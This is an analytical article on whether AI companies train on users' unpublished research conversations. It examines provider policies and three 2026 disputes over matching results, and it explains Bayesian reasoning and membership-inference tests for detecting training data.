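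The article does not name the providers, but the OpenAI rule that applied to the chemist's thumbs-up fits the description. Even somebody who looks for the rule can easily miss it, because OpenAI publishes two pages titled *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The help centre page includes the rule about ratings. The page on the main website, updated on 13 March 2026, has almost the same text but omits that rule. A privacy overview by OpenAI (2025) describes training on feedback from users whose settings allow it. Somebody who read only the main website page and the overview would reasonably conclude that an opt-out also covers ratings.

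The timing makes it worse, because the chemist clicks thumbs-up when the model has finally explained her result correctly, and by then the conversation contains the whole finding.

OpenAI's API customers can share conversations with the company through ratings, but only after an account owner enables this. A member of the organisation who then clicks thumbs-down in OpenAI's testing tool gets the option to share the conversation so far, including uploaded files. Accounts with zero data retention can't opt in. Claude's feedback rules may cover more than deliberate ratings. One blogger claims in *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* that closing this pop-up question also counts as feedback, but one user's account is weak evidence.

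Christakis also found that every provider in the study lets people access consumer conversations for at least some purposes. OpenAI, for example, hired hundreds of contractors to review real chats, according to Ferreira's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI removes the username, but reviewers may still see summaries of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. A summary of the chemist's other chats could easily reveal her field and the problem she is working on.

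Another part of the study is less useful as evidence. Christakis asked the five chatbots how likely unpublished academic ideas were to leak to other users. All of them called the risk very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as using a code name for a new concept. ChatGPT mentioned a small chance that a later answer to someone else might echo a user's framing. Christakis presents these answers as admissions, but a chatbot can't look up its provider's training records and would probably give the same cautious advice whatever the provider did with the data.

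### Companies that publish nothing clear

Large providers at least address the question. Cybernews, a computer security news site, read the privacy policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries for a ranking it published on 18 August 2026. According to Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train*, 42% of the policies did not mention training on user data, and another 21% were too vague about it to be informative. That leaves about 185 companies with a clear answer. The survey also found that 65% were unclear about how long they keep data.

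Some of the coverage overstated this result. Alex Chen (2026), in *63% of Free AI Tools Hide User Data Training, Cybernews Finds*, treats it as proof that companies normally train on user data without telling users. The sample consisted of companies, not free tools, and a company that doesn't mention training may not do any. Many small AI firms build their products on a larger provider's model and have none of their own to train. Their customers still can't tell whether a firm is one of these, and may also need to know the larger provider's terms.

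### Mark Chen's remark

In September 2026, during the argument over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote on X that OpenAI used customers' feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex "in a holistic way", and that every other LLM company did the same. Some readers took the post, which Wu quotes in part, as an admission that the opt-out made no difference.

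Most of what Chen said was already public. OpenAI's help page states that the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex content unless they opt out. That wording only reserves the right to do so, but Chen confirmed that the company uses that right.

The post contains nothing about conversations from business customers or people who had opted out, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's promises to them. The post also leaves "holistic" undefined, and the word could mean training on millions of chats or having a team study common complaints. Chen was talking about two products, whereas OpenAI credits the proof to an internal system. The company's official statement is the more important admission, because the possibility OpenAI could not rule out concerned "our models" in general.

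Chen's claim does not hold for every LLM company, if the companies' own statements are true. King and colleagues mention that Apple says it does not train on user data, and that Proton, which sells private email and other services, says it keeps no logs of chats. The claim fits the default consumer settings of the largest chatbot providers much better.

### What "improve" can cover

Much of the uncertainty comes from broad phrases such as "to improve our services", which could mean anything from training on the text to counting how many laboratories ask about the same salts. These uses have very different consequences for the chemist. Christakis recommends separate controls for training, safety work and product analysis, so that users can allow one and refuse another.

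On its help page, OpenAI promises users who opt out that new conversations "will not be used to train our models". It also says there that data from conversations helps it understand "user needs and preferences". A company can gain that understanding without changing a model's parameters, so opting out of training doesn't clearly prevent it.

De-identified data raises a similar problem. In the policies that King and colleagues read, OpenAI reserved the right to de-identify personal data and use it to improve its services and "to conduct research". Anthropic's version also listed training its models, as far as the law permits. Neither passage, as the study quotes it, mentions the opt-out. The natural reading is that a specific promise not to train on a user's chats overrides a general permission like this one, and a court might well agree, but the companies could remove the doubt by adding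 a sentence that says so. "Research" in a privacy policy presumably meant studying how people use the product originally, but it could now include a provider's own work in mathematics.

Reading more company policies would not settle much. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports on a study that found AI companies withhold key information, and a privacy policy is a poor substitute for that information. A policy covers millions of accounts over several years and does not list which conversations were used to train a particular model or which ones a filter removed.

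A clear promise not to train on conversations is still some evidence that a provider doesn't, because the provider has more to lose if it breaks the promise. Conversations are valuable enough that a company whose policy permits training on them probably does so, and Chen confirmed that OpenAI does. But most of the conversations a policy covers may never be used for training. Cursor and Tencent both discarded a large part of the data they collected, and a provider with far more chats than it needs can be even more selective.

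The documents are most useful for deciding whether a use was wrongful. Training on the chemist's notes would break a promise if she had a business account and never shared feedback, but not if she had a personal account with training switched on. To know which case applies, she needs her account type, her settings and ratings on each date, and the terms in force at the time. She could collect most of that herself, but she still would not know whether the model that found the salt treatment was trained on her notes.

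## Three disputes of 2026 and what they show

In August and September 2026, researchers in three fields saw an AI company announce a result close to work they had discussed with that company's model. Two announcements came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Both companies denied using the conversations, and outsiders had only the dates, the results and the companies' wording as evidence.

A match like this could happen in five ways. Somebody at the company may have looked up the conversations, or training on them may have changed the model. The company may have started on the problem after hearing a rumour. Both sides may have built on the same published work, or the company's model may have found the answer independently. Several can be true at once, and a model that works independently nearly always relies on published work too.

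### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that you can combine and undo. Mathematicians study some infinite groups by imitating them with rearrangements of finite sets, and call a group sofic if these imitations can be made as close as anyone likes. For more than twenty years, nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

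On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had proved that non-sofic groups exist, one of ten results the company released together. OpenAI said the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

Andreas Thom, who works on group theory at TU Dresden, woke up that morning to emails asking for his opinion. Thom (2026) recalls in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that he was astonished and partly relieved. A crucial step of the proof relied on a theory that he and Gábor Kun had published in 2019, and he had always hoped it would have a major application. But he complained to two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, about the announcement's claim that there had been no progress. Sellke largely agreed, and OpenAI changed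 the announcement.

Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing these techniques, and possible extensions of them, with ChatGPT. In the same email, Thom asked whether those sessions were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process", which are two separate questions. Sellke's complete answer was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

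Thom wrote another paper with Kun, then returned to the question in September, when OpenAI answered a similar one from another mathematician. OpenAI denied direct access but did not rule out training use, so Thom could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or only direct access. He calls Sellke's answer "materially misleading" whatever the intent, and wants OpenAI to disclose what it was based on. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his complaint when Notebookcheck reported it.

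Sellke may have answered honestly. Someone who ran the project would probably know whether the model could search users' chats, but would have to check the training records to know whether it had been trained on them. If Sellke had not checked those records, the answer was too confident.

Thom had turned off training on 29 June. He points out that this left earlier conversations, and anything OpenAI had already selected from them, available for training. If he had used the default setting until then, OpenAI probably had permission to train on those sessions. Thom would still object, because he thinks it "ethically indefensible" for a provider to improve a model with users' unpublished research and then race them to publication without their informed consent. Few people who leave a default setting unchanged have given informed consent to that.

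But Thom doesn't claim that the proof shows OpenAI used his chats. He concedes that the techniques were already public, so the model could have learned them without his conversations. He asked because few experts considered his approach the main way to tackle the problem. Methods from the theory of quantum games had looked more promising and had already settled two related problems.

The unusual route is weaker evidence than it seems. If the popular methods could have solved the problem easily, somebody would probably have done it already, so a solution was likely to come from a neglected direction. Whichever neglected theory the model used, its inventors had probably been discussing it with a chatbot in 2026 and would have had the same reason to be suspicious.

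Thom's account also contains good evidence against copying. He calls the crucial step "a really clever use" of his theorem and says he had not found the right setting for it himself, so his chats are unlikely to have contained that step. Training on them might have made the model more inclined to try his theorem, but so would training on the 2019 paper. The published work explains nearly everything. Training on his chats may have helped a little, and there is no sign of direct access or a rumour.

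### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the Navier–Stokes equations

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had more reason to worry because his results were unpublished. He was working with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Buckmaster says the collaboration was private and neither employer was involved.

They were studying whether the equations of fluid motion can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity. In the "forced" version of the problem, a smooth outside force may push the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered this approach over several years, and Buckmaster credits them with its main ideas.

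Buckmaster and Alpöge used several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Progress was slow for most of a year, and then both sides moved very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Prove blowup for the forced Euler equations | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step | |
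| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets its agents to work |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | The mathematician asks for details, to avoid competing |
| 5 September | | The agents prove blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI twice | Finishes its Lean check and tells Buckmaster about the proof |
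| 7 September | Release their results, with Buckmaster's account of the dispute | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, called the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's result settled one of them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved an easier related problem. They believed they had also solved a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but had not finished verifying it.

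During the calls on 6 September, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI denied that the model had looked anything up. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that he "did not get an answer" when he asked again about training. He also wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and added that he was not accusing anyone of anything.

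Others were less careful. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that all the labs "read your chats and copy ideas" every day. In the quoted remark, he gave no evidence and didn't distinguish between reading chats and training on them.

#### What OpenAI denied

In its 8 September post, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work "through any means" before its release. It said the pair's de-identified data was "unlikely" to have contributed, but that it could not rule this out. Bubeck was blunter at a press briefing that day, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

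The next evening OpenAI went further, telling the New York Times "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, "including training". ABC News in Australia published the same statement on 11 September. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the ABC report and asked why the statement covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now be certain of something it had been unable to rule out earlier.

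One innocent explanation would answer both. If OpenAI takes more than two months to clean and select conversations for training, it could be sure that nothing from after early July had reached the model, but unsure about anything older. The quoted statement doesn't include this explanation or any other.

The two months cover the most important part of the work, including the breakthrough of 15 August. Before July, the pair had been working through the literature and improving preliminary results. So if the denial is true, training could have given the model some early ideas and perhaps a preference for the forced approach, but not the proof that made the pair's progress remarkable. The denial also covers only Buckmaster's prompts, not anything Alpöge may have typed into an OpenAI product.

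Setting aside the denial, the dates do not rule out that OpenAI trained the model on the breakthrough. OpenAI began training the model thirteen days after the breakthrough. During the search, it kept training the model and switched the agents to a newer version. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can train on new conversations this quickly, although Cursor was making small adjustments to a coding tool.

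It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have broken a promise by training on the drafts. Buckmaster says he paid OpenAI's large bill from his research funds, but he does not say what type of account he had or whether training was switched on.

#### What probably happened

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had heard the rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to Axios. This accounts for the timing, the most suspicious feature of the case. OpenAI began work two and a half weeks after the breakthrough because people were talking about it, and would have done so whether or not the model had trained on anybody's drafts.

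The amount of detail in the rumour matters, because even the single word "forced" would have been a valuable hint. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. In OpenAI's account, the rumour was vague enough to mislead the company into believing that the pair had already solved Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster considered the forced approach a warning sign. He knew of almost nobody else working on it, and he didn't think a model would choose it within days given only the problem statement. He also says OpenAI first told him the model had received only that statement, but that a more complicated account emerged during the calls, in which a whole team tried one thing after another.

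But the official problem comes in four variants, two of which allow a smooth force. OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents, so some agents would have worked on the forced version in any case. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI's staff also took part in the search, using Codex to collect useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts, a researcher at the company, compared the person in this role to a "bumble bee". Someone in that position could introduce an outside idea without meaning to. According to OpenAI, the prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and it offered to show Buckmaster the prompts. Reading them could reveal whether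 somebody had included a hint, but not what the model had already learned in training.

The mathematical evidence is mixed. While working toward Navier–Stokes, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved blowup without any outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not reached that result, and Bubeck said that the agents' method was totally different from theirs. A model that had learned from the pair's drafts would more likely have reproduced their result, which required an outside force. On the other hand, Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published that method, so the similarity is not strong evidence that the model learned from the drafts.

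Córdoba was "a little bit in shock" at the news, so the method's inventors evidently didn't think the final step was close. The published work therefore explains the result less completely than in Thom's case. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had not taken that step either, so their drafts could not have supplied it. The step most likely came from the model, with about 10,000 agents working on the problem at once.

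Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck pressed for Alpöge's removal as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. If true, this reflects badly on OpenAI's conduct, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the drafts, because a company might behave that way whether or not it had trained on them.

Most likely, a rumour prompted the project, which was then completed using published ideas and an enormous amount of computing. Training on the pair's early drafts may have contributed a little. Direct access is less likely, because OpenAI denied it without qualification, and a false denial would be risky when its own access logs could disprove it.

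### The Copenhagen team's enzymes

Two weeks later, on 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In viruses that infect bacteria, they found a repeating stretch of DNA next to a reverse transcriptase, a known kind of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

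Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised it. His team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that carry them. They had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects what he and others told the New York Times.

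Mestre said he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". In his reported remarks, he did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He has nevertheless decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system" (ART is its name for the enzymes and their repeats). This doesn't answer Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Anthropic also said that its molecular biology team has no access to users' transcripts. That rules out direct access by the people with the most obvious use for his data, but not by other employees.

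The third part was that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". This is broader than either of OpenAI's statements, because it covers every user and has no time limit. It is also puzzling, because Anthropic's 2025 terms let it train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search, or it may not yet have trained on those chats. It may also have used "transcripts" to mean raw chats, in which case the denial would not cover de-identified or derived data. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by naming the model and the kinds of data it meant.

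This match is less suspicious than the other two because two teams that look closely at the same viral DNA will find the same repeats, even if they work independently. Mathematicians can prove the same theorem in many different ways, so a shared method is some evidence that one proof drew on the other. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways.

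The discovery may not have been very difficult either. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic had not done that. The biologist meant this as criticism of the company's claim to a discovery, but it also weakens the suspicion that the company copied, because several teams can easily make such a finding independently.

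Others had evidently noticed the enzymes already. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." If so, somebody at Anthropic could have heard about them from a colleague and directed the search toward them without seeing Mestre's chats.

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role do not rule this out. Its post limited the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis". If the initial prompt was to look for repeats near reverse transcriptases, it already contained most of the answer.

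Independent discovery in shared DNA data, perhaps with some human steering, is the most likely explanation. Training on Mestre's chats is possible if Anthropic's denial was narrower than it sounds. Direct access to the chats is the least likely because, if Anthropic is telling the truth, the people who ran the laboratory had no access to transcripts.

### How much a match should change the estimate

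Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, makes these judgments more precise. It uses three numbers: how likely it seemed before the match that the provider had used the work, how likely a match is if the provider used it, and how likely a match is if the provider did not.

Suppose the chemist's provider announces the salt treatment. Beforehand, she thought there was a 5% chance that it had used her notes. If it had, she thinks there was an 80% chance that its model would announce a matching result. If it had not, she puts the chance at 40%, because the model knows the published chemistry and other laboratories were working on the same problem. (All of these figures are invented.) Then

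P(used, given a match) = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.04 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 9.5%

If 1,000 chemists were in her position, the provider would have used the notes of 50, and 40 of those 50 would see a match. Of the other 950, 380 would also see a match. So of the 420 chemists who see their own idea in the provider's announcement, only 40 would be right to suspect that the provider used their notes. A match nearly doubles the probability that the provider used a chemist's notes, but the suspicion would still be wrong about nine times out of ten.

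The result depends heavily on how likely the match was without any use. The table varies only that probability and keeps the 5% and the 80% fixed.

| What matches (invented cases) | Chance of a match without use | Probability of use after the match |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern that anyone can find in public data | 80% | 5.0% |
| The answer to a problem that many people are working on | 40% | 9.5% |
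| An unusual method | 10% | 30% |
| A peculiar mistake from the notes | 1% | 81% |

The Copenhagen case is close to the top of this table. The Navier–Stokes case falls between the second and third rows because the method was published. None of the researchers has publicly described a mistake of their own that reappeared in a company's result. If the chemist had written 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, and the provider's announcement had repeated the error, she would have far better evidence than if it had repeated a correct answer.

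The 80% also applies only if the notes made a large difference. If the provider had included them just once among trillions of tokens, the chance of a match might have risen from 40% to 41%, and a match would leave her estimate at about 5.1%. A match can help show use that strongly affected the result, such as direct access or deliberate selection for fine-tuning, but it is very weak evidence of routine training, which is the most likely kind of use.

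People can also disagree about the starting figure. Someone who trusts providers less and begins at 20% would end at 33% after the same match. Much of the argument about OpenAI and Anthropic is probably between people who accept the same facts but already had different opinions of the companies.

The same calculation can include denials. Honest companies will nearly always deny misuse, but so will most dishonest ones. If honest companies deny it 95% of the time and dishonest ones 90%, a denial lowers the chemist's estimate only from 9.5% to 9.1%. A denial that specifies the data, the model and the period should count for more, because insiders could contradict it, which makes lying riskier. By that standard, OpenAI's two-month statement is stronger evidence than Sellke's sentence to Thom, even though it covers less.

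### Why striking coincidences mislead

The calculation treats the chemist as if someone had picked her before the announcement, but public disputes start only after someone notices a match. Many thousands of researchers discuss their work with chatbots, and newspapers report only the matches. To judge what a reported match means, you also need to know how many would occur if no provider ever used anyone's work.

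On 6 October OpenAI released another 372 mathematical results, after trying its model on about 4,000 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber.

Suppose that for each result there was a 1% chance that some user had, by pure coincidence, put closely matching unpublished work into ChatGPT during the previous year. That would produce three or four matches on average, and the chance of at least one would be

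1 − 0.99³⁷² ≈ 98%

Even if the chance per result were 0.1%, the chance of at least one match would be 31%. The real chance per result could be higher than 1%, because OpenAI chose problems that mathematicians care about and are therefore working on. Any user whose work matched would have a sincere and alarming story, with drafts and dates to support it, even though OpenAI would have done nothing to cause the resemblance.

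When OpenAI announced the ten results in August, Willison noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success, so readers could not tell whether the proof in Thom's field was one of ten attempts or one of thousands. The October release did give a total, and the model had produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems.

OpenAI could also compare its success rate on problems that users had discussed in training data with its rate on problems that nobody had. A higher rate on the first group would be suggestive but not conclusive, because people tend to discuss problems when a solution seems near. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know which problems users discussed. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, so outsiders can't check whether a person supplied a key idea for the rest.

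People select evidence in a similar way within a single dispute. Those who suspect OpenAI of using Buckmaster's drafts point to the forced approach, the similar method and the dates, while OpenAI's defenders point to the different Euler result. Two long proofs on related subjects will always share some features and differ in others. Choosing which features matter before seeing the provider's proof would be fairer, but hardly anyone expects a dispute early enough to do that.

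Selection can also hide cases in which a provider did use a customer's work. Thom could explain his case on a blog run by Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, and journalists contacted Buckmaster and Mestre. A provider that took an idea from an unknown graduate student might never be questioned about it, especially if the idea appeared in different words two years later. We can therefore learn very little from three disputes in two months about how often providers use their customers' work, since most of the coincidences that researchers notice may be innocent and real cases may go unnoticed.

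## Statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data

A match between two results is weak evidence that a provider trained on somebody's conversations, so the chemist might look for traces in the model. Training on a text slightly raises the probability a model assigns to its tokens, so a model trained on her notes should predict them a little better than it otherwise would. Membership inference tests check for that difference.

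In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues applied the idea to simpler AI systems that sort records into categories. They were concerned about privacy, because if a model has trained on hospital records, a successful test on your record reveals that you were in hospital. Researchers therefore call the tests "attacks", even now that authors want to use them to find out whether a company trained on their books.

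### How a test works

The tester runs the text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The simplest score is the average surprise per token:

score = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens. A low score means that the model found the text easy to predict.

A low score alone isn't evidence of training, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A standard safety warning scores low whether or not the model was trained on that copy of it. The tester therefore needs similar texts that the model was certainly not trained on. In an invented example, the chemist has 200 pages of notes that she never typed into a chatbot, and only two of them score below 2.0. If she uses 2.0 as her threshold for counting a page as used, she will wrongly flag about 1% of unused pages, which is the false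 positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of used texts that the test correctly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

Researchers often summarise a test's performance over all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text that was not in it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

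More elaborate tests try to correct for how easy some texts are to predict. Some compare the score with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, or use only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Others use a reference model, a second model that has not trained on the text, to estimate how predictable the text is without training on it.

### What an alarm is worth

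Suppose that a provider used 10% of the texts in question, and that a test catches 5% of used texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Of 1,000 texts, the provider used 100, and the test flags 5 of them. It also flags 9 of the 900 that the provider never used. That makes 14 alarms, of which only 5 are right:

P(used, given an alarm) = (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 36%

An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability that the provider trained on the text from 10% to 36%. But if the provider had trained on only 1% of the texts, about 95% of alarms would be false.

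A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The provider used 95 of the 986 texts that the test did not flag, or 9.6%. Because a negative result barely changes the estimate, a provider can't use a test like this to show that it didn't use a text.

These error rates are realistic. If the scores of used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, catching 5% of used texts at a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on open models whose training data is public, and the best average AUC was also about 0.68. One of the simplest tests, which uses the compression program, did as well as any other.

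### Early successes that turned out to be differences in date

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests that had seemed to work well on large language models. On models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the tests barely beat guessing. The models had processed an enormous amount of text only once or a few times, so each text left little trace. Unused articles can also share many phrases with articles that the developers did use, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

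*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a popular test had looked better than it was because it was distinguishing old articles from new ones. The test's inventors had compared old Wikipedia articles, which the model had trained on, with articles from 2023 onward, which it could not have seen. The test scored an AUC of about 0.7 on this comparison but only about 0.5 when both groups came from the same period. Maini and colleagues then replaced the articles used in training with old Wikipedia text that the developers had kept out of training. The AUC was still 0.7, although the model had trained on neither group.

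Differences in subject can mislead a test even more. In one experiment in *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026), a test separated general questions from mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.949, even though the model had trained on none of them. Another experiment set thresholds for detecting computer code. The tests were right about 70% of the time on average when the comparison texts were unused code, and 59% when they were mathematics. Shi and colleagues found that mismatches could move an AUC by as much as 0.42, and that the same mismatch raised the results of some tests and lowered those of others.

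The chemist could easily make this mistake by comparing her 2026 chats with her 2024 notebooks. The test might then detect a change of topic or her more casual style when writing to a chatbot.

### The strongest tests of 2025 and 2026

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that, for smaller models, the poor results of 2024 did not arise simply because researchers were using tests that needed little computation. They used one of the best tests available, which compares a model's score on a text with the scores of many reference models, about half of which were trained on that text. They needed more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

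The test beat guessing, but after one pass over a normal amount of data its AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the data made detection much easier, raising the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts that a model processed late in training were also easier to detect. For many individual texts the result was close to chance, and training again with the data in a different order could reverse it.

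Hayes and colleagues trained the model on half of the candidate texts. Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently, 713 were in the training data, whereas random guessing would have found about 500. If they had trained on only 10% of the candidates, about 22% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been in the training data.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves much clearer traces. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that looks only at the places where the model predicts the next token wrongly. If the model was trained on the text, the correct token is often more probable at these places than it was before fine-tuning, though still not the model's first choice. The score is the sum of the increases in the correct tokens' probabilities at these places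 divided by the sum of the decreases.

At a 1% false positive rate, this test detected 66.3% of the encyclopedia passages used to fine-tune GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. In the example with 1,000 texts, about 88% of the texts flagged by such a test would have been in the training data. The test detected 46.7% of the news texts used to fine-tune Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The detection rate also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. On another set of news texts, the test detected 99.0% when fine-tuning changed all of Llama 2's parameters, but only 17.6% when fine-tuning changed a small set of added parameters.

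Large providers fine-tune on far more data than this. Zhang, Liu and Wei tested the same texts while increasing the amount of other training data. One test's AUC fell from 0.927 with 20,000 training examples to 0.517 with a million. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a realistic sequence, starting with 2.15 million questions and answers. The best of 13 tests averaged 0.558.

### Results on chats and on later stages of training

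The table shows how much the stage of training matters. The first two columns of results come from the best test in *WildTrace*. The last column comes from *OLMo-Detect*, which included real conversations from WildChat. That column averages the results of the better tests over models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Kind of training | General questions (AUC) | Mathematics (AUC) | Real chats (AUC) |
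|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Training on a better and a worse answer | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.49 | 0.55 | Not tested |

The 0.62 is the closest we have to a direct measurement for the chemist's case. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a test with that score would catch about 3% of the chats used in training at a 1% false positive rate. If the provider had used 10% of the chats, about one in four of those the test flagged would have been used. These figures may be optimistic, because the models in *OLMo-Detect* had typically seen each chat twice.

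Fine-tuning is probably easier to detect because it makes the exact words of an answer more likely. Training on pairs only makes one answer more likely relative to another, and reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it generated itself. A provider could use either of the last two methods to train on ratings, so the chemist's thumbs-up might influence a model in a way current tests can't detect.

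Her notes could also shape the model's answers without becoming much more probable themselves. Zhang, Liu and Wei explain that developers who fine-tune on a conversation usually train the model to predict only the answers, with the user's messages as context. She would do better to test the answers that restated her finding. But the provider's own model wrote those answers, so a later version would probably assign them a high probability even if it had not been trained on them.

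Some material is much easier to detect. In *OLMo-Detect*, the better tests reached about 0.9 on collections of school mathematics problems. The models had seen some of the less detectable texts more often, so repetition doesn't explain the difference. Mathematics discussions from web forums scored only about 0.6, so a mathematician's chats might not be easy to detect.

### Pooling weak signals over many texts

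A membership test that is only slightly better than guessing on one text can still be useful when applied to a thousand. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models, tests whether a provider used a whole collection, such as all of an author's chapters. The author supplies the suspect texts and a private set of similar texts that the provider could not have seen. The tester divides each set in two and runs 52 membership tests on the first halves to learn which tests separate the two sets. The tester then uses a weighted combination of those tests to score each text in the second halves, and runs a standard statistical test to check whether the two sets' average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

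A test that barely separates individual texts can still detect a difference between large groups of them. If a test has an AUC of 0.55, the average scores of texts used in training and texts not used differ by only about 0.18 standard deviations. With 100 texts in each group, the expected difference is 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. With 1,000 texts in each group, it is 4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than one time in 25,000.

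Maini and colleagues tested open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They detected the training data in all 20 kinds of text they tried, with no false alarms on unused text. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) also found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests work on large models only when the tester pools several documents.

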